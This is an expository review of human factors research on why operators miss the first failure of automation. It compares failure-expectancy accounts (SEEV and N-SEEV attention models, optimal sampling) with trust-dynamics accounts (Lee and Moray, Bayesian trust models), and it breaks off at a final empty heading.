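# Low failure expectancy and slow-changing trust as explanations of missed first automation failures

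## What a first-failure miss is and how it has been explained

A first-failure miss occurs when an operator fails to detect, or detects too late, the first error an automated system makes in the operator's experience. Automation does much of the moment-to-moment work in cockpits, control rooms and power plants, while people supervise it to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have found that people often supervise badly when the automation has given them no trouble. They explain first-failure misses either by what the operator has learned to expect or by the operator's trust in the automation.

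### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, reproduced the situation in the laboratory with a simplified flight simulation. In the full version, participants manually kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any that strayed from the normal range. Participants also had to watch the gauges and respond if the automation failed to correct an abnormal reading.

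Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, and the automation failed once in each, either early or late. About half of the participants who had to do all the tasks detected the failure, compared with most of those who only had to watch the engine gauges.

The failure cannot have been too faint to see, because people with no other task saw it. The joystick and fuel-tank tasks presumably drew the other participants' eyes away from it, though detection scores alone cannot show where anyone was looking.

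Timing also mattered, though less consistently. Among participants with several tasks, more caught a failure in the first ten minutes of a session than in the last ten. Either kind of explanation can account for this, because an operator has more reason to trust the automation and expect no failure after twenty-five flawless minutes than after five. But Molloy and Parasuraman found the same decline in a simple watch-keeping task they included for comparison, and no decline among participants who monitored only the engine gauges. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals get worse within the first half-hour, with or without automation, so some of the late misses may be ordinary loss of vigilance. The steady performance of the gauges-only participants is also hard to explain if a clean record is enough by itself to produce a miss, since they saw the same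 clean record as everyone else but had no competing task.

The word "first" is ambiguous in the two-session design. The experimenters counted the failure in the second session as the second, but as far as a participant who had missed the earlier one and never learned of it knew, the automation had never failed. The definition is therefore based on the operator's experience, because a failure the operator doesn't know about can't change their expectation or trust.

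### Terms

Several terms in this literature have overlapping meanings in everyday speech, and the argument depends on distinguishing them. The examples below come from the engine-monitoring task or from a decision aid, a system that recommends what to do and leaves the action to a person.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The readings or scene from which an operator could check the automation independently | The engine gauges themselves |
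| Reliance | Not acting because the automation signals nothing | A participant leaves the engine alone because the automation gives no sign of trouble |
| Compliance | Acting as an alarm or recommendation from the automation directs | A pilot climbs because a collision-avoidance aid recommends climbing |
| Omission error | Failing to act on a problem the automation did not report | A participant never responds to the gauge that the automation left uncorrected |
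| Commission error | Following automated advice that is wrong | An officer engages the target an aid proposes, when the map shows a better choice |
| Failure expectancy | The operator's learned estimate of how likely the automation is to fail in the next period | After 25 clean minutes, a participant puts the chance of a failure in the next minute near zero |
| Trust | The attitude that the automation will help achieve one's goals in an uncertain situation | Asked to rate the engine automation, a participant marks the top of the scale |

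An operator who relies on a silent alarm saves effort, and this does no harm as long as the silence is justified. Reliance becomes an omission error, and compliance a commission error, only when the automation fails. Joachim Meyer, who drew the distinction for warning systems in papers of 2001 and 2004, argued that frequent false alarms reduce compliance and frequent missed events reduce reliance. Before the automation's first failure, the operator has experienced neither kind of mistake and so has no reason to reduce either reliance or compliance.

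Failure expectancy is the probability of failure that an operator assigns to the automation, and it can be checked against the true failure rate. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a rating scale, and the top rating does not correspond to any particular number of failures per hour. Two operators could agree exactly on how often the engine automation fails and still differ in how willing they are to leave the engine to it.

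Complacency and automation bias are older labels, and researchers distinguish them in different ways. Complacency usually means poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working, while automation bias usually means relying on a decision aid instead of examining the case oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), classified both omission and commission errors under automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), studied the first failure after a run of correct advice and distinguished the labels by the aid's mistake, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. An operator who overlooks a problem because the aid stayed silent can thus be a case of automation bias in one paper and of complacency in the other, so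 it is safer to name the error than to use either label.

### The two accounts

According to the expectancy account, an operator who sees no failures learns that they are rare and so checks the automated task less often. Looking at the engine gauges means looking away from the joystick task, where something is always happening, so the operator rarely checks the gauges and is looking elsewhere when the failure comes.

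The trust account also starts from the automation's failure-free record. Good performance builds trust, and trust has inertia, meaning it changes less than new evidence warrants. The operator may look directly at the abnormal gauge and still leave the matter to the automation, because one bad reading has not yet undone the trust built up over half an hour of good ones.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey connect the first-failure effect with high initial trust, and they cite John Lee and Neville Moray's finding that trust recovers slowly after a fault has damaged it. They also describe complacency as an active reallocation of attention, in which an operator under load moves attention from the automated task to the manual ones. In their summary the two phenomena overlap, "with attention playing a central role". This description does not exclude trust, since an operator might move attention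 away from the gauges because he or she trusts the automation to monitor them.

Slow recovery of trust after a fault could explain why operators catch the second and third failures, since the first lowers their trust and it stays low for a while, but not why they missed the first. To explain that miss, the trust account needs either a high initial level of trust or a separate claim that trust falls slowly while the first failure is unfolding. If trust dropped sharply at the first failure and climbed slowly afterwards, that would support what Lee and Moray found about recovery but count against the claim that trust falls slowly.

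The attentional description is also incomplete, because it covers how competing tasks drew the operator's attention away but not what the operator believed about the automation at the time. Shifting attention need not even be a mistake. Someone with two demanding tasks, and a third that the automation has handled without trouble for twenty minutes, has good reason to favour the first two. If failures are very rare, an operator who divides attention sensibly will still miss some of them, so a single miss is not enough to judge whether attention was divided sensibly.

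Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency appears in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The finding in experts suggests that the laboratory effect is not limited to students who do not know the job. The finding on practice is harder to interpret without knowing whether the automation failed during practice. On the expectancy account, more hours with flawless automation should make monitoring worse, but practice that includes failures should help if the operator notices them.

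### How secure the effect is

The term "first-failure effect" comes from work by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000) on displays that cue a viewer's attention to a target. It usually means that people perform worse at the first failure than at later ones. This is a stronger claim than that people miss first failures, because operators might miss the first failure and then go on missing others at the same rate. Something like this happened in the 1993 experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, where detection was poor after about 20 minutes under automation of constant reliability, although that automation had been failing all along. Molloy and Parasuraman's striking results hardly bear on the stronger claim, because they gave participants only one failure per session.

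The term also has a second sense in the literature. Wickens and Xu (2002) argued that trust and reliance drop more after the first failure than after later ones. This sense concerns what happens after a failure, whereas the usual sense concerns performance during it. One effect could occur without the other, since an operator might catch the first failure promptly but lose a great deal of trust over it, or miss it entirely and lose none.

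Direct evidence that people perform worse at an automated aid's first failure than at later ones is mixed. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found this pattern in a simulated battlefield task, in which participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target while an aid supplied information or proposed pairings. The aid was right on only 60 or 80 per cent of trials, depending on the condition, so the effect does not require a very long flawless record. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) did not find the pattern consistently among pilots using a traffic display with an imperfect predictor of where nearby aircraft were heading.

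These experiments differ in task, participants and type of automation, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. The results are also likely to be unstable because each participant can experience a first failure only once, so a group of 12 yields only 12 observations. If 6 of the 12 detect the failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 21 to 79 per cent. Doubling the group to 24, with 12 detections, narrows the interval only to about 29 to 71 per cent. Data on later failures are easier to collect because one participant can supply many observations.

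Experimenters cannot vary the order of first and later failures. The first failure always comes when participants have had the least practice at everything, including the manual tasks. Better performance at the third failure may therefore reflect what participants have learned about the automation, or just more practice with the manual tasks. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a second group that has its first failure when the original group has its third, after the same amount of time on the tasks. If the second group does worse at that point, practice with the tasks cannot explain the difference.

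The spacing between failures may be another source of disagreement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), participants caught silent defects, errors with no outward sign, more often when the defect came immediately after a visible failure. One participant, on learning that a task that had seemed to go well had failed, suspected a trap and "checked more thoroughly in the second round". The advantage diminished when a correct interaction came in between. If wariness fades that quickly in other settings, the size of a first-failure effect should depend on how closely the failures follow one another. Operators would be alert to a second failure soon after the first, but after a stretch of good performance they would be about as unprepared as they were for the first. This is conjecture, and checking an agent's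 finished work is very different from watching gauges.

*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that apparent success may restore trust and so make people feel less need for scrutiny. That is possible, but trust that a single success can restore differs from the trust Lee and Moray described, which recovers slowly.

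## How learned expectancy directs where operators look

The expectancy account rests on three claims. First, a run of successes lowers an operator's failure expectancy. Second, low expectancy reduces visual sampling, which is how often and for how long the operator looks at a given display. Third, an operator who does not look at a failure while it is visible will miss it. If all three are true, anyone who learns from experience and has several things to watch will miss some first failures, regardless of how they feel about the automation. Each claim could be false even if the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

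### Learning that failures are rare

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates how a clean record could lower an operator's expectancy of failure. If an operator starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after n successes and no failures, their estimate of the chance of failure on the next occasion is 1/(n + 2). The estimate falls from 0.5 at the outset to 0.143 after 5 successes and 0.045 after 20. These numbers do not come from real operators.

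The first 5 successes lower the estimate by about 0.36, and the next 15 lower it by only another 0.1. For k failures in n occasions, the rule gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), so an operator who notices one failure after 20 successes moves from 0.045 to 0.087. Another 20 successes bring the estimate back to 0.047, almost the same as before the failure.

The weak point is the assumption that operators start out expecting an even chance of failure, which hardly anyone believes of a working autopilot. Suppose instead that an operator arrives with an estimate of 0.01, as if he or she had already seen 98 successes. Another 20 successes in the experiment lower it only to 0.008, which is too small a change to matter. The operator's low failure expectancy then comes almost entirely from instructions, reputation or other machines. In that case expectancy might explain why people miss first failures,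 but not why they should miss more of them after a longer clean run. One experiment with a decision aid fits this account, since 20 correct diagnoses had no more effect than 5, although under the rule of succession with an even start the estimate would have fallen by two-thirds between the fifth and the twentieth.

Detection scores cannot show whether an operator learned during the session that failures are rare or assumed so from the start. Experimenters could find out by asking operators to estimate the chance of a failure before the session and at intervals during it.

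### Where the eyes go next

Work on visual sampling began with John Senders, who in the 1960s studied how people divide their attention among several moving dials. He applied a result from information theory. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times per second, an observer can reconstruct the whole signal from 2W evenly spaced samples per second. An observer therefore has to look every 5 seconds at a needle that swings back and forth at most once in 10 seconds, but only every 50 seconds at one whose fastest swing takes 100 seconds. Senders found that people looked more often at the faster dials, although they looked at slow dials somewhat more than the theory required and at fast ones somewhat less. Bandwidth, the rate at which a display changes, became the standard measure of how much an observer expects to find there.

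Under Senders's theory, operators would look less at automated systems. When automation holds the engine readings steady, it lowers the bandwidth of the engine gauges, so a well-practised observer needs to look at them less. But the theory concerns signals that vary continuously. A failure that happens once, after half an hour without any, has no bandwidth in this sense, so Senders's theorem doesn't specify how often to look for it.

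Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has studied pilots' attention for decades, extended Senders's idea with several collaborators into a model called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. The model gives each display a score for how strongly it attracts the eyes:

A = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for the four terms, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, and the small letters are weights that the modeller chooses. Salience (S) is how much a location stands out from its background. Effort (EF) grows with the distance the eyes have to travel, so the formula subtracts it. Expectancy (EX) is how likely the viewer is to see an event at that location. Value (V) is the priority of the task that the display serves multiplied by the display's relevance to that task.

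Failure expectancy belongs in the EX term, but it is only part of what modellers usually put there. They tend to set EX from bandwidth, which they can measure from the display without asking the operator. If a needle keeps straying and the automation keeps correcting it, the gauge has a high bandwidth, but the operator's failure expectancy may be close to zero. To represent the expectancy account, EX for an automated display would have to follow the operator's estimate of how likely it is that something there needs attention.

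A two-display example with invented numbers shows the effect. The operator has a joystick task and a set of automated engine gauges. All the weights are 1, and each display's share of looks is its score divided by the sum of both scores.

| | Joystick display | Engine gauges at the start | Engine gauges after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effort | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
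| Expectancy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Value | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

At the start, the gauges receive 1.0/2.8 of the looks, or 36 per cent. After the clean run, they receive 0.55/2.35, or 23 per cent. Expectancy has fallen by nine-tenths but looking by only about a third, because the gauges' value still draws operators' attention. Even with expectancy at zero, the gauges would receive 22 per cent of the looks.

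The result depends heavily on adding the terms, which keeps some of the operator's attention on an important display even when he or she expects nothing there. The expected benefit of a look, however, is the chance of finding something multiplied by the value of finding it. If expectancy and value are multiplied in the example and everything else stays the same, the gauges' share falls from 23 per cent to 3 per cent, so the operator almost stops looking at them.

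The claim that low expectancy reduces sampling is also most open to challenge here. A pilot may think an engine fire almost impossible and still glance at the fire light, because missing a fire could be fatal. Training can have the same effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots keep their eyes outside the cockpit more than half the time, and a pilot who follows that advice will scan the sky even when expecting to find nothing there.

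SEEV predicts where pilots look. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and the way pilots divided their attention in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. For light aircraft, Wickens and colleagues report that it explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in how long pilots looked at each area. These results are good evidence for the four terms taken together, but they mostly concern differences between displays, such as why pilots look at the attitude indicator more than the radio. The expectancy account requires that the same operator look less at the same display the longer the automation runs without failing.

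### When the look comes too late

Suppose that a failure stays visible for 10 seconds, that the operator looks at the display at random times, and that every look at a visible failure catches it. If the average interval between looks is T seconds, the chance of no look during those 10 seconds is exp(−10/T), so the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−10/T). The operator detects the failure with probability 0.86 if the average interval is 5 seconds, 0.63 if it is 10 seconds, 0.39 if it is 20 seconds and 0.22 if it is 40 seconds. These figures too are illustrative, and they are sensitive to how long the failure stays visible. If it stayed visible for a minute, an operator who looks every 40 seconds on average would catch it with probability 0.78.

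In this calculation, sampling has to fall a long way before operators miss many failures. People scanning a cockpit make about two fixations per second. At that rate, the operator in the two-display example looks at the gauges every 1.4 seconds at the start and every 2.1 seconds after the clean run, and in both cases almost never misses a 10-second failure. In the version that multiplies expectancy by value, the interval after the clean run is about 17 seconds and the chance of detection is 0.44. So looking less at reliable automation can explain missed failures only if the gaps between looks become comparable to the time the failure is visible.

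Detection usually depends on looking, but there are exceptions. People notice some things out of the corner of the eye, and a large flashing light can draw the gaze to a display the operator had been ignoring. People also look directly at things and fail to notice them. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) superimposed the automated task on the manual one, so that both were in view on a single display, but participants still monitored the automated task poorly. The expectancy account can explain that result only by adding that low expectancy also makes people less likely to notice what they look at. A later section describes eye-movement records from operators who missed failures, which give some idea of how often people look without noticing.

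A later version of the model, N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing), accounts for peripheral vision. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009, *N-SEEV*) designed it to predict how people divide attention among displays, how likely their eyes are to move from one display to another, and how many eye movements they need before they fixate a new signal. The model first moves a simulated eye around the cockpit according to SEEV. The modeller then introduces an event at some location, with its own salience, expectancy and value. How soon the eye reaches the event depends on these settings and on how far from the event it was looking when the event began. If the eye does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the simulation counts a miss. Repeating the simulation many times gives a miss rate.

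Wickens and colleagues tested N-SEEV on 25 pooled sets of results from flight simulators in which pilots met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path or a warning light on the panel. They separated "black swans", the first or only unexpected event a pilot met, from "gray swans", any later ones. Outside the window, pilots missed 50 per cent of the black swans and 23 per cent of the gray swans. On the instrument panel, they missed 41 per cent of each.

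The expectancy account predicts the figures for outside events but not those for the instrument panel, where most automation failures show up. Wickens and colleagues found the panel result surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden an effect. This is possible, because the pooled studies differed in much besides expectancy, but the same differences could equally have inflated the effect for outside events. For example, more of the black-swan studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a corridor for the pilot to fly through, and pilots following the corridor tend to keep their eyes on it.

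The modellers predicted the miss rates by setting the expectancy of the event to 0 for black swans and 0.2 for gray swans, then running each of six conditions 1,000 times. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, and each prediction fell within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. With only six points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.20 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the 7.5-second limit had no firm basis. They chose it because it fitted an earlier experiment and gave the best correlation with the pooled data, so the test was not entirely independent of the data.

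N-SEEV predicted the effect of competition between displays best and the effect of expectancy worst. Pilots missed 55 per cent of outside black swans with the highway display and 33 per cent without it, and the model predicted a difference of about that size. The observed difference between black and gray swans was 27 percentage points, but the simulated difference was only about 10. Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that highway displays were overrepresented in the black-swan studies. The other is that an event nobody has yet experienced differs in kind from a rare one, so lowering expectancy from 0.2 to 0 has a larger effect than the size of the change suggests.

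If the second explanation is right, the rule of succession describes the operator poorly before the first failure. Its estimate of the probability of failure shrinks with every success but never reaches zero. An operator who has not thought of failure is in a different state from one who puts its probability at 0.045, and a single failure, or perhaps a single warning, could change that state all at once. The pooled results cannot show which explanation is right, partly because few of the events were automation failures. A pilot who does not expect an aircraft on the runway may still have definite expectations about the autopilot.

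### Whether looking rarely is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected to researchers treating missed failures as evidence that operators were complacent, since even sensible monitoring will miss some rare failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their objection to the label: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". How often operators look at a display should depend on how likely it is to need attention, how serious it would be to miss something there and what else they neglect by looking at it. If the automation hardly ever fails, the best policy may be to look at it rarely.

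Moray (2003) proposed comparing how often operators look with how often they optimally should. He called operators complacent if they look less often than the optimum, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look at the optimal rate. Researchers therefore need to work out how often an operator should have looked before calling that operator complacent.

A simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose each look at the automated display causes a loss c, because the operator neglects other tasks meanwhile, and each second's delay in noticing a failure causes a loss K. Failures occur at a rate of λ per second. If the operator looks at random times, T seconds apart on average, the expected loss per second is c/T from looking plus λKT from delays. The total is lowest when T = √(c/(λK)). If c is 1, K is 10 and there is one failure per 1,000 seconds, the operator should look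 every 10 seconds on average. If the automation is a hundred times more reliable, the best interval is ten times longer, or 100 seconds. On these assumptions, a sensible operator looks less often at more reliable automation.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, reached a different conclusion. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. If that result holds for the task, participants had no good reason to look at the automation less when it was more reliable.

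Their result and Moray's argument can both be correct, because the best policy depends on how failures do damage. The calculation above assumes that damage accumulates until the operator notices. Suppose instead that each failure is visible for w seconds and then does a fixed amount of damage M if the operator has not caught it. An operator who looks at regular intervals catches every failure by looking once every w seconds, and gains nothing by looking more often. If the interval T is longer than w, the operator catches a fraction w/T of the failures, and the total cost per second is λM + (c − λMw)/T. If λMw is greater than c, lengthening the interval raises this cost, so the operator should look once every w seconds. If λMw is less than c, the operator should never look.

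Suppose there is a 10-second window for catching a failure, and the penalty is 1 for each look and 10,000 for each missed failure. Looking every 10 seconds is then the best policy, whatever the automation's reliability, until failures become rarer than one in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. This is only one way the best strategy could be independent of reliability, and Bagheri and Jamieson's model may reach that result differently. But it shows that Moray's defence of the operator has to be made task by task. Occasional looks are enough for a slow drift that anyone can correct later, while a brief and dangerous failure may require frequent looks, even from an operator who has never seen it happen.

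Bagheri and Jamieson also applied their model to previously reported data. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently, which fits the view that they monitored poorly. But they became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

This is awkward for the expectancy account as well. If participants were learning that the automation hardly ever failed and were looking at it less and less, their monitoring should have drifted further from the optimum, which did not depend on reliability. They may have looked less at the automation but made up for it by scanning the manual tasks better, since the model scores the whole strategy and not just looks at one display. The participants also may not have shared the modellers' view of how serious a missed failure was. Someone who cares more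 about the joystick score than the engine will divide attention differently without making any mistake.

Whether rare sampling is optimal matters for judging the operator, but much less for explaining the miss. An operator who looks at the gauges every 100 seconds for good reasons will miss a 10-second failure just as often as one who does so out of laziness. The expectancy account requires only that operators look rarely because of what they have learned.

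### Putting rare failures into design tools

Engineers want to know how operators will handle a failure before building a system. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend models such as SEEV for narrowing down possible display layouts. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA's software for simulating human operator performance, to guide the simulated operator's attention.

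Sebok and Wickens (2017) described three design tools that account for the operator's response to a rare automation failure. An earlier analysis of 16 experiments had found that when automation does more of the work, people and automation together perform better in routine conditions and worse when the automation fails. Sebok and Wickens were concerned with this pattern, which they call the lumberjack analogy (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). All three tools use N-SEEV to predict whether the operator will notice the failure, and low expectancy lengthens the predicted time to notice it.

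The tool for flight management systems, the computers that help pilots plan and fly a route, warns designers about display changes that pilots are likely to miss. A design gets a worse score if an important change is inconspicuous, far from where the pilot is looking, unexpected or likely to come when the pilot is busy. Five raters used the tool to assess three systems, and the ranking matched what the developers had expected. That match is useful evidence that the tool's advice is sensible, but nobody measured whether pilots missed any changes.

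Another tool simulates an astronaut moving a robotic arm of the kind used on the International Space Station. In the matching experiment, 36 highly trained participants worked by hand, with a display of the recommended path, or with an autopilot. The more the automation did, the better they performed in routine operation and the worse they detected and managed failures. The model predicted that, as automation increased, participants would look less at the displays that reveal a wrong trajectory. Its predictions of complacency correlated with the experimental results at 0.97.

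That correlation comes from three conditions, and three random points will produce one of that size, positive or negative, about 16 per cent of the time. The model also predicted fewer looks under the autopilot both because participants expected fewer failures and because the autopilot moved the arm more smoothly, which gave them less to watch. Since the model combined these two effects, its good fit cannot show how much expectancy contributed.

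The remaining tool models an astronaut who moves the robotic arm while monitoring an automated system that controls the cabin air. In the test, a decision aid helped participants deal with faults in the air system until, at the end of the experiment, it unexpectedly gave no advice. The model predicted how long participants took to detect and repair a fault with and without the aid, at higher and lower workload. Its predictions correlated with the measured times at 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair.

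Four conditions are again very few, and losing the aid took away help as well as surprising people, so any model that predicted slower responses without it would have got much of the pattern right. Users of this tool also have to specify whether a failure is expected, just as the N-SEEV modellers chose 0 for a black swan. The simulated operator starts with the low expectancy that a real one is supposed to learn from a run of successes, so even an excellent fit does not test that learning.

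## How trust forms and how fast it changes

The trust account has three steps: successes build trust, trust has inertia, and an operator whose trust is still high defers to the automation even when evidence of an error is visible. Trust has inertia if it changes slowly, whether it is high or low. An operator's moderate trust has inertia if it hardly changes whatever happens, and very high trust lacks inertia if it collapses at the first sign of trouble.

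### What trust rests on

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that links belief to behaviour. Operators' beliefs about the automation shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on the automation. They act on that intention if time and workload allow. The paper distinguishes three kinds of information that support trust: performance (how well the automation has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

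A failure-free run directly increases only performance-based trust, which rests on the automation's observed performance. An operator may also trust an autopilot because they understand how it steers or know what its designers meant it to do, and one failure doesn't necessarily undermine either reason. Lee and See, drawing on research into trust between people, argue that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with only one. The same failure could therefore remove most of an operator's trust if that trust rests only on performance, but very little if it also has other bases.

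There is good evidence that successes build trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people 40 trials of a memory test. On each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a decision aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average.

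However, participants already had some trust in machines before the trials, averaging about 70 out of 100 on a questionnaire about machines in general. Their scores still predicted trust after the last trial. With equally reliable aids, a participant who scored 10 points higher on the questionnaire ended with trust about 4.5 points higher, while an extra 10 percentage points of reliability added about 13 points. Initial trust may therefore persist through 40 trials, though some people may give high ratings on any scale.

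### The pasteurizer experiments

John Lee and Neville Moray were among the first to track trust from trial to trial, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. In the first experiment, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial.

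Yang and colleagues report that the experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) add that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell a lot when it failed.

Lee and Moray first predicted trust from the current trial alone, using the plant's output as a share of its input and whether a fault had occurred. That left out history, so they moved to a time-series model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write as follows:

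T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, F represents a fault and a(t) is random variation. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and A₂ is negative if faults lower it. φ₂ and φ₃ carry over some of the effect of the previous trial's performance and faults. Inertia comes mainly from φ₁, the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over to the current one. If φ₁ is 0, previous trust makes no difference, and if it is close to 1, trust changes slowly.

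The equation includes only one earlier trial because, according to Raeth and Reising (1998) in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adding more did not improve the fit to Lee and Moray's data. A fault can still affect ratings for many trials through φ₁ alone, since trust on the previous trial already depends on trust on the trial before it.

Suppose, using invented values, that trust is steady at 8, φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is 0, performance stays constant, and a fault subtracts 2 points on each trial where it is present.

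| Trials since the fault began | Trust, if the fault lasts one trial | Trust, if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fault trial) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

The same φ₁ governs how fast trust falls and how fast it recovers. After the one-trial fault, the fall looks sudden and the recovery gradual only because the fault lasts a single trial. When the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 3, and only 40 per cent of the eventual fall comes on the first trial. If someone then repaired the pump, trust would recover at the same rate.

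In Lee and Moray's data, inertia in trust is clearest in the recovery. Trust dropped as soon as the pump failed and took several trials to return. The evidence for inertia when trust falls is weaker. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation that includes these experiments, reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults extended over several trials. For a continuous fault, this could mean that trust kept falling for some time after a large first drop, or that it fell quickly and operators then adjusted slowly to working with the fault.

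Even if these data showed a prolonged fall in trust, we would learn little about a failure that an operator has to catch within seconds. Participants rated their trust once per trial, after it ended. If trust lagged behind the evidence for the first half-minute of a fault and then caught up, the drop would look immediate in the ratings.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence of an attitude. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions told participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Participants may therefore have rated how well the plant was running instead of how much they trusted it. Part of φ₁ could also come from the rating procedure, since someone who marked 7 last time may start from 7 and adjust.

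Later models allow trust to rise and fall differently. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a switched linear model, which switches between sets of coefficients so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. *Human Autonomy Teaming* proposes a model that borrows the idea of inertia from the delayed response of materials, so that how trust changes also depends on how long it has stayed at a good or bad level. This would suit the trust account well, because half an hour of flawless automation would then make trust harder to shift than five minutes would, but it is only a proposal.

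### How much one failure should count

A Bayesian model shows more exactly what it means for trust to change too little. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) treats trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape. The first increases with each success and the second with each failure. Average trust is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

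Suppose an operator starts with one notional success and one notional failure, so that trust begins at 1/2. After 20 successes, it is 21/22, or 0.95. If one failure then adds 1 to the failure count, trust falls to 21/23, or 0.91. If it adds 10, trust falls to 21/32, or 0.66. The same failure after the same history can therefore lower trust slightly or sharply, depending on how heavily the operator weights failures.

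After a run of n successes and then one failure with weight w, trust is (n + 1)/(n + 2 + w). It is higher when the run is longer and lower when the failure has more weight.

| Successes before the first failure | Trust before | Trust after, if the failure counts once | Trust after, if it counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

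Recovery is slow in either case. Trust returns to its old level only after w(n + 1) further successes, where n is the number of successes before the failure and w is the weight given to the failure. After a run of 20, that means 21 successes if the failure counted once and 210 if it counted ten times. A high weight on failures is therefore enough to make trust fall quickly and recover slowly, without a separate mechanism for recovery.

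The table also shows where the Bayesian model differs from Lee and Moray's. In the Bayesian model, the first failure lowers trust less after a longer run of successes, whereas in their equation a fault subtracts the same amount however long the automation has run without one. Experimenters could compare the two models by giving different groups their first failure after 5, 20 or 100 successes and asking for a trust rating immediately before and after it.

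With equal weights, trust in this model is exactly 1 minus the failure estimate from Laplace's rule of succession, and that estimate is 1/22 after 20 successes. An operator who thinks the automation has a fixed, unknown failure rate, and has no prior view about what it is, should therefore lower their trust from 0.95 to 0.91 after the first failure. That change is small, but it is not the kind of inertia the trust account depends on.

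Someone who thinks the automation may have broken down should lower their trust far more after a failure. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the automation has developed a lasting fault that makes it fail every time, and that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 occasions. Before any failure, the operator should put the chance that it will work next time at 0.99. After a single failure, the chance of a lasting fault rises to 91 per cent, and the operator should put the chance that it will work next time at only 0.09. By this standard, an operator whose trust fell to 0.66 would have a great deal of inertia, even though they gave the failure the weight of ten. To show that trust has inertia, researchers therefore have to say what the operator had reason to believe about how the automation fails, and few trust experiments do.

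Guo and Yang compared their model with two others, including a version of Lee and Moray's, and theirs best predicted the trust ratings of 39 participants. One reason they suggest is that trust stabilizes as people gain experience with the same system, which their model captures and the linear models don't. Their model worked well for many participants, but not all. Dekarske and colleagues describe similar studies that sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The last two names suggest people whose ratings fluctuate or stay low.

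### Trust from one trial to the next

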